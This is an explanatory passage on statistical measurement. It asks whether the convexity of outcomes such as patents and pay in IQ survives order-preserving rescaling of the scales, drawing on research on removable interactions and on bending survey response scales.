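A researcher with real data can compare three groups of people at a time, using the definition in *The Extension of Majorization Inequalities within the Framework of Relative Convexity* (Niculescu and Popovici, 2006). Suppose that groups at IQs of 100, 115 and 130 average 1, 2 and 4 patents per 1,000 people and earn €40,000, €52,000 and €67,600. Each extra €10,000 of pay then goes with 0.83 extra patents per 1,000 people between the lower two groups and 1.28 between the upper two. Patents are convex relative to pay if the number of extra patents per extra €10,000 never falls as pay rises, whichever three groups are compared. In the invented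 figures that illustrated anchoring to pay in euros, that number fell at each step, so patents were less convex than pay, even though both were convex in IQ.

The formula assumes that both curves are strictly increasing. If employers pay everyone between IQ 115 and IQ 130 the same salary while patents double over that range, the same pay corresponds to many levels of patents, so no function φ can map pay to patents. Organizations with only a few pay grades come close to this.

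Some pairs of curves can't be ranked by convexity. For example, if the number of extra patents per extra euro rises up to IQ 130 and falls above it, neither curve is more convex than the other over the whole range.

The shape of the curve still depends on the units of the outcomes, as it did when we plotted pay in dollars and in logarithms. Patents rise as pay to the power 2.64, which is an upward curve, but the logarithm of patents plotted against the logarithm of pay is a straight line.

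Errors in the test need not change the exponent relating patents to pay. Suppose that one standard deviation of true ability doubles patents and multiplies pay by 1.3, and that the test correlates at 0.8 with true ability. If both are normally distributed, one standard deviation of test score multiplies patents by 1.74 and pay by 1.23. Both effects shrink in the same proportion in logs, so the exponent is still 2.64.

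### Interactions that cross and interactions that don't

Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied test performance as an outcome. They often look for interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when coaching helps strong pupils more than weak ones. A claim of convexity has the same form, since it implies that 15 more IQ points add more output for more able people than for less able ones.

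*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus 1978) explains which interactions depend on the scale. Loftus imagined an experiment that tests people's memory after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. The share of correct answers falls faster in one condition, but people need not be forgetting faster there, because the share may not rise in a straight line with the amount of information in memory. Loftus drew four rising curves that could link the share of correct answers to the information in memory. Forgetting was still faster in that condition with two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions with another, and slower with the last.

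Rescaling can remove or reverse an interaction. Suppose coaching raises every weak pupil's score from 10 to 20 and every strong pupil's from 30 to 60. Strong pupils gain three times as many points. If we take logarithms, the two groups gain the same amount, because both scores double. If we relabel each score *s* as −100/*s*, weak pupils go from −10 to −5 and strong pupils from −3.3 to −1.7, so weak pupils gain three times as much. All three scales put the scores in the same order.

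Now suppose that coaching raises every weak pupil's score from 10 to 20 but lowers every strong pupil's from 60 to 50, perhaps because it takes up time they would have used better. Every order-preserving scale puts 20 above 10 and 50 below 60, so coaching helps weak pupils and harms strong ones on all of them. Psychologists call this a crossover interaction, and no order-preserving rescaling can remove it.

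Even in this example, the average effect of coaching depends on the scale. It is zero in points, positive in logarithms and negative if we square the scores. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue that this problem is general. An experiment with two factors at two levels each, such as coaching or none for weak or strong pupils, yields three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction. They argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable.

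Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, examined all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 statistically significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. Only four (6%) were clearly of the kind that no rescaling can remove, and 20 were removable. The other 42 were borderline because one factor seemed to have no effect in one of the conditions. No rescaling removes such an interaction if the effect is exactly zero, but a small experiment can rarely tell zero from a small effect. Many articles also reported too little for a firm classification, so Wagenmakers and colleagues sorted 34 of the 66 by eye from the graphs.

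They also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, a graph of a removable interaction along with a researcher's conclusion about memory. Only four recognized the problem. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned it.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Arguably, this scepticism goes too far. A scale could put 99% of the distance from IQ 55 to IQ 145 between 129 and 130 and still rank everyone in the same order, but nobody would defend it. If a result fails only on scales like that, we have little reason to doubt it.

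Wagenmakers and colleagues accept part of this. They advise researchers to repeat the analysis on several plausible scales, such as the logarithm and the reciprocal of a response time, and to trust a pattern more if it appears on all of them. But they doubt that any single scale is the proper one. They also think researchers can always legitimately describe the raw data, for example by saying that older people recalled fewer words after a week. The problem arises when a researcher turns that description into a claim about how fast memory itself decays.

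Loftus showed that partial knowledge of the scale can be enough to compare gains. Suppose coaching raises weak pupils' scores from 10 to 20 and strong pupils' scores from 30 to 60, and we know only that scores rise more and more slowly as the underlying quantity grows. The strong pupils' underlying gain is then more than three times the weak pupils' gain, so coaching helps strong pupils more.

The same reasoning applies to IQ. If each IQ point stands for no more ability than the point below it, any curve that is convex in IQ is also convex in ability, whatever the exact spacing. If points near the bottom of the scale stand for more ability than points higher up, which is one reading of Hunt's brain-injury example, such a curve is even more convex in ability than in IQ. If points at the top stand for more ability than points lower down, the curve could be straight or concave in ability.

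### How far must a scale bend?

A researcher can measure how far a scale has to bend before a result changes, instead of simply accepting or rejecting the scale. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Kaiser and Lepinteur did this for survey questions that ask people to rate, for instance, their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Economists usually treat the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. Bond and Lang (2019) had argued that some relabelling that keeps the answers in the same order can reverse virtually any finding from such scales.

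Kaiser and Lepinteur measure the bend by the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by the largest value it could have. If there are *n* gaps and *g* is each gap's share of the whole scale, this works out as

*C* = √((*n* × Σ*g*² − 1) / (*n* − 1)).

*C* is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale.

To see how the test works, suppose that supervisors rate two groups of employees from 1 to 4.

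| | Rating of 2 or more | Rating of 3 or more | Rating of 4 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 2.7 |
| Group B | 80% | 50% | 30% | 2.6 |

The average rating is 1 plus the sum of the three shares, because each share is the proportion of people who cross one gap. If the gaps are unequal, each share is weighted by the size of its gap. Group A's lead is proportional to *g*₁ + *g*₂ − *g*₃, so group B moves ahead if the top gap is more than half the scale. The smallest departure from equal gaps that brings the groups level makes the top gap twice as large as each of the others, which gives a *C* of 0.25. If group A had been ahead on all three shares, no relabelling could have put group B ahead.

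To provide a benchmark for values such as 0.25, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in the US and the UK to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, with the distances they had in mind when they rated their lives. The average *C* was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how they adjusted for careless answers, and almost nobody exceeded 0.50. They also asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10, and comparing these ratings with the heights people reported gave a *C* of about 0.14. These are averages across people who bend the scale in different ways, so 0.20 is a rough guide rather than a limit.

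They then re-ran the analyses of 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contain 28,522 estimates. For about 25% of the estimates, some relabelling with a *C* of at most 0.20 reverses the sign. With no limit on *C*, the share is about 60%. Most of these estimates were for control variables. The estimates that the papers based their conclusions on almost never changed sign within the plausible range if they were statistically significant at the 5% level.

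Relative sizes were much less stable. In studies that included both unemployment and income, the effect of unemployment was, on average, between two and five times that of a one-unit rise in log income if the scale bends by a plausible amount, and between one and ten times if any bend is allowed. This is a problem for claims of convexity, which depend on the relative sizes of two steps in output, whereas the claim that output rises with ability depends only on a sign.

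### Bending the IQ scale

If output is lognormal and an IQ test ranks people perfectly, the three 15-point steps from 100 to 145 add 1.7, 4.7 and 12.7 to output. To straighten the curve, we have to rescale ability so that each step is proportional to the output it adds. The step from 130 to 145 then counts for 7.4 times as much ability as the step from 100 to 115. The three steps take up 9%, 24% and 67% of the distance from 100 to 145, and *C* is 0.52.

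At realistic correlations, a much smaller bend is enough.

| Correlation between IQ and log output | Ability in the step from 130 to 145, relative to the step from 100 to 115, that straightens the curve | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 0.17 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the bend is about as large as the one people apply to an ordinary survey question. At each of the three correlations, about half as much bending is enough to make the curve non-convex at a single point.

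The survey benchmark may not apply to IQ, because people can't report how much ability lies between 130 and 145 the way they can report what distances they had in mind when they rated their lives. The scales that researchers already use give very different distances. On the percentile scale, the step from 130 to 145 is a sixteenth as long as the step from 100 to 115. On the odds version of the Rasch scale, it is about 14 times as long, if the success rate on a typical question rises from 10% to 90% over 50 IQ points. So even the 7.4-fold stretch, which looks extreme by the standards of survey answers, lies within the range of scales that fit the test data equally well. Calling it implausible would require an argument against measuring ability in odds.

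A researcher can avoid that argument by reporting how much the ability scale would have to be stretched to remove the convexity. At a correlation of 0.3, the step from IQ 130 to 145 adds more output per unit of ability than the step from 100 to 115 unless it contains at least 1.8 times as much ability. This is true on every scale, and readers with a view about the spacing of IQ points can use it to decide whether the curve is convex.
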